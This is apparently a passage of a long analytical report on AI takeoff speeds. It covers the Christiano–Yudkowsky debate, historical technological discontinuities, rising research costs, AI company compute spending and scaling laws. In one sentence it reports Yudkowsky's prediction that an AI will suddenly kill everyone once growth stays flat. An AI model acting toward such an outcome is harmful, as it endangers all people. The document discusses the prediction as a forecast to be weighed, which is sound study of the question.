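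Amazon and Bitcoin are not very good examples of a sudden jump, because both are about how a market divides the rewards. An online shop can be nearly as good as Amazon for its customers and still go bankrupt. These examples do suggest that one AI company could end up with most of the money or power even if its models were only slightly ahead. The Wright brothers are a better objection to Christiano's argument. An aircraft either gets off the ground or doesn't, so their earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of the Flyer. But few people were working on powered flight and there was little money in it, so the field mostly lacked the competition that his argument relies on.

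Yudkowsky complained more broadly that the essay treats smooth progress as the default and keeps that default by explaining away every exception. He said someone could write the same kind of essay with fast takeoff as the default. His complaint is fair, and the best way to answer it is to count how often technologies have made sudden jumps.

### Ten jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the main attempt to find and measure sudden jumps in past technological progress. The researchers collected inventions that looked likely to have caused jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they chose something measurable, such as the height of the tallest structure, and gathered historical figures. Then they compared every new data point with the previous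 trend. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate. Because it took only five years, it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

In 38 trends, they found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. These came from 63 events, only ten of which produced a discontinuity that was both large (at least a century of progress) and robust (the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it).

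| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
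| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

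(The telegraph appears twice because the first cable failed after about a month.)

Several famous inventions are missing from the survey's list of discontinuities. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in deaths from syphilis, and the printing press's effect is clearer as faster growth than as a jump. The survey included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

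Some of the ten support Christiano's argument from competition, because hardly anyone was trying to break those records. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun shot higher than anything before it, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and served mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace found that trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than conventional explosives.

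The transatlantic flight is a more worrying model for AI. The Wright Flyer was about as fast as an ocean liner, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes took another sixteen years to gain the necessary range of about 1,600 miles, and all the speed they had gained in the meantime then affected the transatlantic record at once. Similarly, a model that can't be trusted to work alone may get much better at everything else, and companies will gain all those improvements together when it becomes reliable enough. This would be a jump in the work AI is given to do, and careful observers could see it coming, as they could have with the aeroplane.

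The estimate that the *Great Eastern* came 400 years early assumes that ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. The sizes of British warships followed a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The singularity in ship size did not arrive, and by Grace's account, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

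The base rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per year or per amount of progress. The trends AI Impacts studied had large, robust discontinuities at an average rate of 0.1% a year, so a given trend would have about a 1% chance of one in any decade. But those discontinuities also accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 14% figure seems more relevant to whether AI will cross some important level in a jump, because AI may make a great deal of progress in a few years. However, it is too high as an estimate for ordinary technologies, since the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds.

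A bigger problem with applying any of this to AI is that the field moves so fast. A jump equal to two years of progress would be too small for the survey to count, but at the recent pace of growth in time horizons, it would take a model from 20-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a working year. In slow-moving fields, a modest improvement can equal a century of progress. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, for example, structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres.

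Whether AI belongs in this reference class is partly a matter of judgment. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and a physicist could have given good reasons in advance to expect a jump. Nobody has pointed to anything equivalent in AI, and the field has had decades of work and, lately, huge investment, so easy leaps are less likely to remain. The survey is good evidence against assuming a jump by default, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that helps build its own successor, since none of the other technologies did research.

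Fifteen of the 38 trends in Grace's study had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace tentatively concluded that a jump is a sign of faster progress to come. AI progress also sped up after its recent jumps, at the first reasoning models and probably at Claude Mythos Preview.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

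Yudkowsky had already debated much the same subject with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress. MIRI (2021) published Yudkowsky's exchanges with Christiano as part of a longer series of conversations.

Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually in each field. Once its output matched that of humans, he expected its impact to take roughly a year to double, rather than weeks. He thought coding assistants would start out bad, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. He also expected investment in AI and its hardware to reach trillions of dollars.

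Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep earlier systems from having much effect on output, and that the decisive system would be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale. He did not claim to know how AI would get there, and was more confident in predicting what happens after it far surpasses humans. This frustrated Christiano, who felt that someone who accuses others of being caught unprepared should make predictions of his own.

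AI progress in coding has gone much as Christiano described. Time horizons have risen from minutes to about a day, and no single step has matched two years of earlier progress. World output still grows at about 3% a year. This fits Yudkowsky's view that bureaucracy causes delays, but it doesn't count against Christiano yet, since he never said the four-year doubling of output would have started by now.

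They also tried to test their views against smaller events. In a later conversation (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari video games unusually quickly, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the results were true. Two weeks earlier, he had called another item "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. But they struggled to find questions on which they clearly disagreed and that events would settle in time to matter.

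### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of this happening at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem in advance by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

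In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Traders on prediction markets had considered this unlikely, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). A later comment on Christiano's post records that he confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won their bet.

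Yudkowsky's win is only modest evidence for his view, because both men had expected no gold and he had merely given it twice the probability that Christiano had. The result doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's model is the better one. Without a gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano said beforehand that a gold might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling odds of 30 to 70 gives a probability of 46%, which is close to his estimate, but this calculation assumes that the bet is a fair test of the two views.

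There are good reasons not to count Christiano's Math Olympiad forecast against his argument for continuity. That argument is about crowded, profitable fields, whereas he pointed out that AI theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, had attracted little investment and had little economic importance. The forecast was also rough. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, he recalled that his first snap judgment had been far more extreme, and that he had changed it within a week after looking at some problems. He did accept that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which does count against his sense of timing.

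The choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25. Two months earlier, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 in the US national competition. The sixth IMO problem was rated 50, and no AI system found even the right answer to it that year. Christiano's other prediction was therefore not disproved in 2025. The gold medal mostly showed that the models had become more reliable, since they had only one submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

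Although AI reached IMO gold sooner than Christiano expected, the result followed earlier progress. In 2024, Google's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), presented the gold as the latest in a series of tests whose problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and now 100 minutes.

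## Why research becomes more expensive as a field advances

AI can speed up AI research without speeding up AI progress, if each advance takes enough extra work. In most of the fields that economists have measured, the extra work has been considerable. Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that the same percentage improvement takes more research than it used to. If ten engineers once made an engine 5% more efficient every year and it now takes a hundred to do that, ideas about engines are ten times as hard to find, even though the engine is still improving by 5% a year.

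### Where the extra work comes from

The most obvious cause is that researchers first try the ideas that look cheap and promising, which leaves harder ones for their successors. Economists call this fishing-out, by analogy with depleting a pond. Discoveries also provide tools that make later discoveries easier, so the term refers to the net of the two effects.

Newcomers may also have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites work by another economist, Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. For *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (2024), Harrison looked for similar signs in about 6,600 AI papers from 1983 to 2023 and found that the average numbers of co-authors and references both rose. This is weak evidence, because publishing habits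 have changed too. A commenter suggested that graduate students now have to produce more papers and share the work to keep up, and Harrison agreed that the original wording had been too strong.

Adding researchers also leads to duplicated work, known as stepping on toes. If ten teams each pick one of ten promising ideas at random, without knowing what the others are doing, they will cover 6.5 ideas on average. Twenty teams will cover 8.8, so doubling the number of teams increases the number of ideas covered by only 35%. AI companies that keep their methods secret can duplicate each other's work in a similar way. Duplication falls if some teams stop work, but this does not replenish the ideas that researchers have already used up.

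Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, mention another possible cause, proposed by Ekerdt and Wu. People differ in their talent for research, so as the research sector grows and draws more people from other jobs, the average researcher becomes less productive. Ekerdt and Wu expect this decline to be temporary.

Much of this would be different for AI researchers. A new copy of a trained model doesn't need years of study, and the thousandth copy is as able as the first. Harrison points out that a sufficiently advanced AI could read all the relevant papers. But copies of one model may well think of the same experiment at the same time, so unless they coordinate, they could duplicate more work than people do. Fishing-out affects AI and human researchers equally, since the ideas people have already found are no longer left for AI to discover.

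### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Bloom and colleagues begin with an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises output by a given percentage, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research input. For the input, the paper mostly uses research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It concedes that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

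The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The number grew by around 35% a year for nearly half a century, but sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

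The pattern is similar in other fields. According to the magazine Asterisk, yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues found comparable declines in research productivity for cancer and heart disease treatments. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies in their sample, although their company data are less reliable.

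Research productivity appears to have fallen across the US economy as a whole, even though people keep opening new fields, as they did with steam, electricity and semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues tested whether new fields make up for the decline within each one, using US figures since the 1930s. Research effort had risen 23-fold, while productivity growth (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) had slowed by a factor of a little under two. Together these imply a 41-fold fall in research productivity. The measure of research effort is crude, since the official statistics behind it also count investment in music, books and films, but no plausible correction would remove a factor of 41.

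Growth stayed fairly steady in these cases because research effort rose about as fast as research productivity fell. A chart of chip density alone would show a smooth exponential curve but not the rising cost of sustaining it.

Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so quickly. On this view, ideas get harder to find as a field makes progress, regardless of how long that progress takes. A field that compressed forty years of progress into four would also face forty years' worth of added difficulty in those four years.

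Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the paper, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Counting the transistors added gives a very different result. Over 43 years of Moore's Law, chip density rose about three-million-fold, so a doubling at the end added three million times as many transistors as a doubling at the start. That took eighteen times as many researchers, so each was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971. For AI, though, percentages are the natural choice. Algorithmic efficiency multiplies training compute, so a threefold gain triples effective compute whenever it comes.

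### Whether ideas or growth became scarce

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a seed company that keeps inventing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and the company's researchers would appear to be failing.

Fort and colleagues tried to study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They linked US patents to census records covering all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In their data too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then looked for a shortage of ideas in several ways.

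The number of patents per dollar of research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977, according to Asterisk, though the data are noisy enough that the rise may not be real. Fort and colleagues found that this ratio fell among publicly listed companies. Earlier researchers often relied on such companies, which may be why they thought patents were getting more expensive. The patents had not become trivial either, since the number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning those whose text resembles later patents more than earlier ones, tripled.

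They also estimated that, within a given firm, a 10% increase in research spending went with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the money produced the patents. Even the later figure implies that a firm that doubles its research spending gets only about 40% more patents. Duplicated research and a shortage of good projects inside any one firm could be part of the reason.

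Finally, firms whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But after allowing for patents, Fort and colleagues found that the growth firms had in common declined, so something was holding back the whole economy, particularly after 2002.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (the think tank where Goldschlag works), suggests three causes: ideas spreading more slowly between firms, slower growth in the labour supply (which has meant fewer start-ups), and large companies using political connections to keep out competitors. Asterisk blames markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have taken market share from more productive ones.

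The patent data are a serious challenge to the economy-wide result, but many ideas never become patents, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that those could be the important ones. They also say the common slowdown might partly reflect firms learning less from each other's ideas, which would make ideas part of the explanation again.

Their objection seems weakest for Moore's Law. A crop yield depends on what farmers plant, while chip density is much closer to a direct measure of what engineers can do. Chip companies may have spent some of their budgets on things other than density, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 18. Algorithmic efficiency in AI resembles chip density more than it resembles sales per worker, so the evidence from chips is probably the better guide to AI research.

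### What extra AI researchers would do

If Bloom and colleagues are right that ideas get harder to find, a field can compensate by adding researchers, and AI could supply them in huge numbers. But a one-time increase speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose the chip industry had suddenly multiplied its research staff by 18, with no duplicated work and no physical limits. Chip density would at first have doubled at a rate of nine times a year instead of once every two years. Going by the historical record, though, each doubling makes the next one about 14% more work. Density would have doubled six times in the first year, and the pace would have dropped to about four doublings a year by the end of it. After 14 years, the industry would have been back to one doubling every two years. Density would by then have doubled 21 times instead of seven, a very large gain, but keeping up the faster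 pace would have required ever more researchers. In AI, unlike in chips, progress in the field could itself supply those researchers.

If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers would find plenty of ideas, but many would do little for economic growth. The Economic Innovation Group expects even "a country of geniuses", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of capable AI agents, would face the same obstacles as other inventors.

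Those obstacles matter much less inside an AI company. When its researchers find a better training method, they can use it in the next run without winning customers, waiting for a competitor to fail or persuading a farmer. So if the findings of Fort and colleagues applied to AI research, they would make rapid improvement in AI more likely and a rapid economic boom less likely. This would be much like Yudkowsky's prediction that the economy will hardly change until very late.

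### What AI companies now spend

AI companies have raised their inputs far faster than the chip industry ever did. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At Anthropic's rate, spending rises 18-fold in about two years, while chip research took more than four decades to grow that much.

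The rise within 2026 was steep even by this standard. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. The bill roughly tripled between the first quarter and the third.

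Part of this increase came from higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company was buying some of its compute on short contracts, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year deals. Much of the money also went on serving customers, who brought in $17 billion that quarter. Anthropic has not published how much it spends on experiments or on final training runs, so the total can't be read as a research budget. It does set an upper limit on what the company's research could have cost in compute.

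Companies seldom reveal what a training run costs, so the nearest substitute is the cost of the machines. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the purchase price of the leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every 13 months and their performance every nine months. A leading supercomputer therefore cost almost twice as much as one from a year earlier, even though each unit of computing had become cheaper.

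Anthropic's staff also grew 2.7-fold a year, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. These figures cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. Personnel cost the company $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, much of it in shares, and compute cost almost three times as much.

The company has also promised to spend much more. Its amended IPO prospectus of November 2026 discloses commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

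These sums cover many years, up to twenty for some contracts, but they only make sense if annual spending keeps rising. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $895.4 billion would last 22 years, yet one group of five-year leases, for data centres that only Anthropic will use, alone comes to $25 billion a year.

A smooth capability curve could depend on growing inputs, as Moore's Law depended on a growing number of engineers. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. If each year's gain costs four times as much as the previous year's, a chart of the scores will still show a straight line, but extending that line assumes that funding will keep quadrupling every year.

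### If the supply of computing power grows more slowly

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 growth came from an unusual rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

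Sales are still rising steeply, and the world had more than 15 million H100s' worth of AI computing power by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The leading companies have so far grown faster than the market.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on chip density | 1.07-fold | 1971–2014 | Bloom and colleagues |
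| New AI computing capacity worldwide | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's staff | 2.7-fold | End of 2024 to September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 | Josh You |

If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the company's share of that supply must rise by 60% a year. A company that started with a tenth of the world's new chips would need all of them within five years. Similarly, the largest data centre can grow faster than the total supply only while it can draw chips away from smaller ones. In the long run, therefore, the inputs to frontier AI can't grow faster than the world's chip supply.

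Money may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that, by the third quarter of that year, five of the largest builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would together be investing more than their operations brought in. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

If every doubling of inputs produces about the same amount of progress, the pace of progress depends on how often inputs double. Inputs that grow sixfold a year double about every four and a half months, while inputs that grow 2.5-fold a year double about every nine. Slowing from the first rate to the second would eventually cut the pace of progress by about half.

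If research stopped growing, progress would probably slow gradually rather than halt suddenly, because the research programme would continue at its existing size. If the chip industry had frozen its research staff, the same arithmetic as before implies that the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four over about 15 years. Easy ideas run out much faster in AI, so progress there would slow sooner, but still gradually.

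Growth in chip supply slowed after 2023, but the ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster in 2024. Several factors may explain this. Chips bought in the rush of 2023 took time to install and use. Reasoning models opened up a new way to apply computing power, with easy gains still available. The leading companies took a larger share of the chips, and AI began to help with the research. The supply figures alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed, but the first three can't compensate for slower supply growth indefinitely.

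Help from AI could offset the rising cost of research if it keeps increasing, and Anthropic is openly relying on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

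## What more spending on frontier training buys

AI companies keep enlarging their training runs because bigger runs have reliably produced better base models. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to many training runs, mostly small ones, and use to predict the results of much larger ones.

### How loss falls as compute grows

The simplest scaling law is a power law:

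loss = k × C^(−a)

In the formula L = kC^(−a), L is the loss, C is training compute, k is a constant, and a sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A loss that starts at 1.00 falls to 0.89 after one tenfold increase, 0.79 after two and 0.71 after three. The third increase removes slightly less loss than the first but costs a hundred times as much.

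The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI. Its curves stayed smooth over several powers of ten, which gave companies some confidence that a much larger run would be worth paying for.

Taken literally, the formula says that enough compute would bring the loss down to zero. That can't happen with real text, because no amount of training reveals which word a stranger will choose after "I really like". Later scaling laws therefore add an irreducible term, E, for the loss that even a perfect predictor would have:

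loss = E + k × C^(−a)

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, estimated E at 1.69 for their own training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They also separated the contribution of the model's size from that of its data:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so a company that keeps adding weights without adding data will eventually gain almost nothing. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. DeepMind used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla also did better on most benchmarks. This was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, since about the same number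 of operations produced a better model.

When weights and data are optimally balanced, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. For Chinchilla, that would have been about 0.07, or only 4% of its total loss, because most of the total was the floor. Nobody knows where the floor lies for the code that OpenAI uses as its test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges.

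Companies have since deliberately moved away from Chinchilla's balance. They train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than it recommends, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). A small model trained for a very long time costs more to produce than a larger one with the same loss, but it costs less to run, and companies run their models an enormous number of times.

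A scaling law holds only for a fixed recipe. With the exponent of 0.05, quadrupling compute cuts the loss by 7%. If a better recipe also triples algorithmic efficiency, effective compute rises twelvefold and the loss falls by 12% in total. Someone who sees only the two losses can't tell how much of the improvement came from spending more on compute.

### Whether small improvements in loss are worth the money

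Because the exponent is so small, multiplying compute by a fixed factor lowers the loss by nearly the same amount each time, at least over a limited range. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this roughly logarithmic relation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He adds that the economic value of each further step in intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he sees no reason for companies to stop raising their investment. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), takes the same relation as evidence that the returns are poor. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

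Ord and Altman can both be right about the curve, because Ord describes how much compute accuracy requires and Altman describes how much that accuracy is worth. Suppose intelligence is the natural logarithm of compute, C, and value is e^(m × intelligence). Value then equals C^m. If m is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute yields ten times the value, and spending eventually stops paying for itself. If m is 1.2, it yields about 250 times the value. Altman's claim is stronger still, because super-exponential value would eventually outgrow C^m for any fixed m, but he offers little evidence for it. Revenue is the obvious place to look, but it also depends on competition and on how quickly customers learn to use the models.

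A small change in loss could matter a lot. Most tokens, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a common word, are easy to predict. If a model improves on only one token in every hundred, raising the probability of the right one from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by just 0.04. But if that token is the step on which a proof depends, the model has gone from almost never finding the step to finding it half the time.

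People were already arguing about this after GPT-3. In the discussion thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one commenter thought the model was only one or two years ahead of ordinary progress and wondered why so many people were impressed. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text. The first commenter may well have been right about the trend, but people had noticed that GPT-3 could do new things.

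### Reinforcement learning

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point gap equals about 17 months of progress at the pace since 2024. Lorica credits much of the gap to reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss.

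These gains also take a lot of computation, because reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each operation. In pretraining, a model that reads 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 corrections. In reinforcement learning, it might write 10,000 tokens to attempt one problem and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. If it always fails or always succeeds, the grade carries no information. Training therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time. A better base model can solve more hard problems some of the time, so the returns to reinforcement learning depend partly on pretraining.

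In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) tried to quantify the returns using charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, using roughly 100 times more computing power at run time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Based on the slope of the reinforcement learning chart, the same rise would have needed about 10,000 times more of that training. These figures cover only one model on one test, and companies have had time to improve their methods since. But a 10,000-fold increase is affordable only if the starting amount is tiny.

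Spending on reinforcement learning was tiny at first, which may explain why it looked like such a bargain. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Raising spending on reinforcement learning tenfold, to 10, increases the total bill by only 9%. Another tenfold increase, to 100, raises the bill by 82%, and a third, to 1,000, multiplies it by five and a half. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, progress should be unusually fast while reinforcement learning spending catches up with pretraining, and slow down afterwards.

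The slowdown had not appeared in time horizons by late 2026. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* reported that the horizons of recent models were doubling about every three and a half months, and METR's estimate in November was almost the same. Either reinforcement learning still had cheap gains left, or another source of gains replaced them as they ran out.

The gains may also have arrived at different companies in different years. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) split the ECI record by company. The 2024 acceleration was at OpenAI, with nothing similar at Anthropic. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and its models overtook OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic about a year behind. On this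 reading, reinforcement learning doubled each company's pace once, and the pace was steady before and after.

If that is right, Anthropic's recent acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. But the comment relies on a few noisy scores per company, and similar-looking bends can have different causes. The timing of one company's bend isn't enough to overturn METR's finding, based on internal data, that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, but it is a reason to ask how much of the speed-up would have happened anyway.

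### Longer reasoning at run time

A company can also improve results after training by letting the model compute for longer on each problem. The simplest way is to have the model make many attempts. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a computer can recognise a correct answer, 100 independent attempts will include a correct one 63% of the time, and 1,000 will almost always include one. Reasoning models instead use their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, to check results or abandon a bad approach. Neither method changes the weights, so neither affects the pretraining loss. Pachocki also says, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), that a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

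A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Recent progress may therefore be partly an illusion, with companies setting each new record by spending more on each task until the AI costs more than a person doing the same work.

A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed a sensible test, which is to compare how quickly the cost of running the models on METR's tasks doubles with how quickly the time horizon doubles. If both double at the same rate, the models' cost for each hour's worth of human work stays the same. If the cost doubles faster, each hour's worth becomes more expensive and will eventually cost as much as human labour.

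The effects of run-time reasoning and reinforcement learning are hard to separate in the historical record. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, greater run-time compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Each also makes the other more effective, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. Crediting the whole acceleration of 2024 to either one would be a mistake.

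### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

Many people assumed, as attention turned to reasoning models, that pretraining had stopped improving, and OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 partly support this. Overfeed.news reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz infers from the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. GPT-4.5 is the exception because it was a larger model, and it scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

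During the flat years, more spending on training could still lower a model's loss, as it did with GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but smaller reasoning models soon surpassed it on difficult problems, even though they were worse at predicting text.

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the losses of the 13 models and found that the best place for the join was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. They left out a newer internal OpenAI model, whose loss is even lower. The size of the speedup depends on the fit, and Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

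An ordinary scaling law would not produce this steepening curve. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law gives slightly smaller falls in loss each year, so the curve should flatten. It would steepen only if the growth factor itself rose over time.

Using the exponent of 0.05 as a rough guide, and starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires effective compute to grow about 1.6-fold, while a fall of 0.156 requires about 45-fold growth. The exponent was measured on text other than OpenAI's code, and adding a floor would change both figures, but the difference between them would remain large. Neither rate looks normal for a year, because OpenAI's spending alone grew far more than 1.6-fold and no company can buy 45 times as many chips every year.

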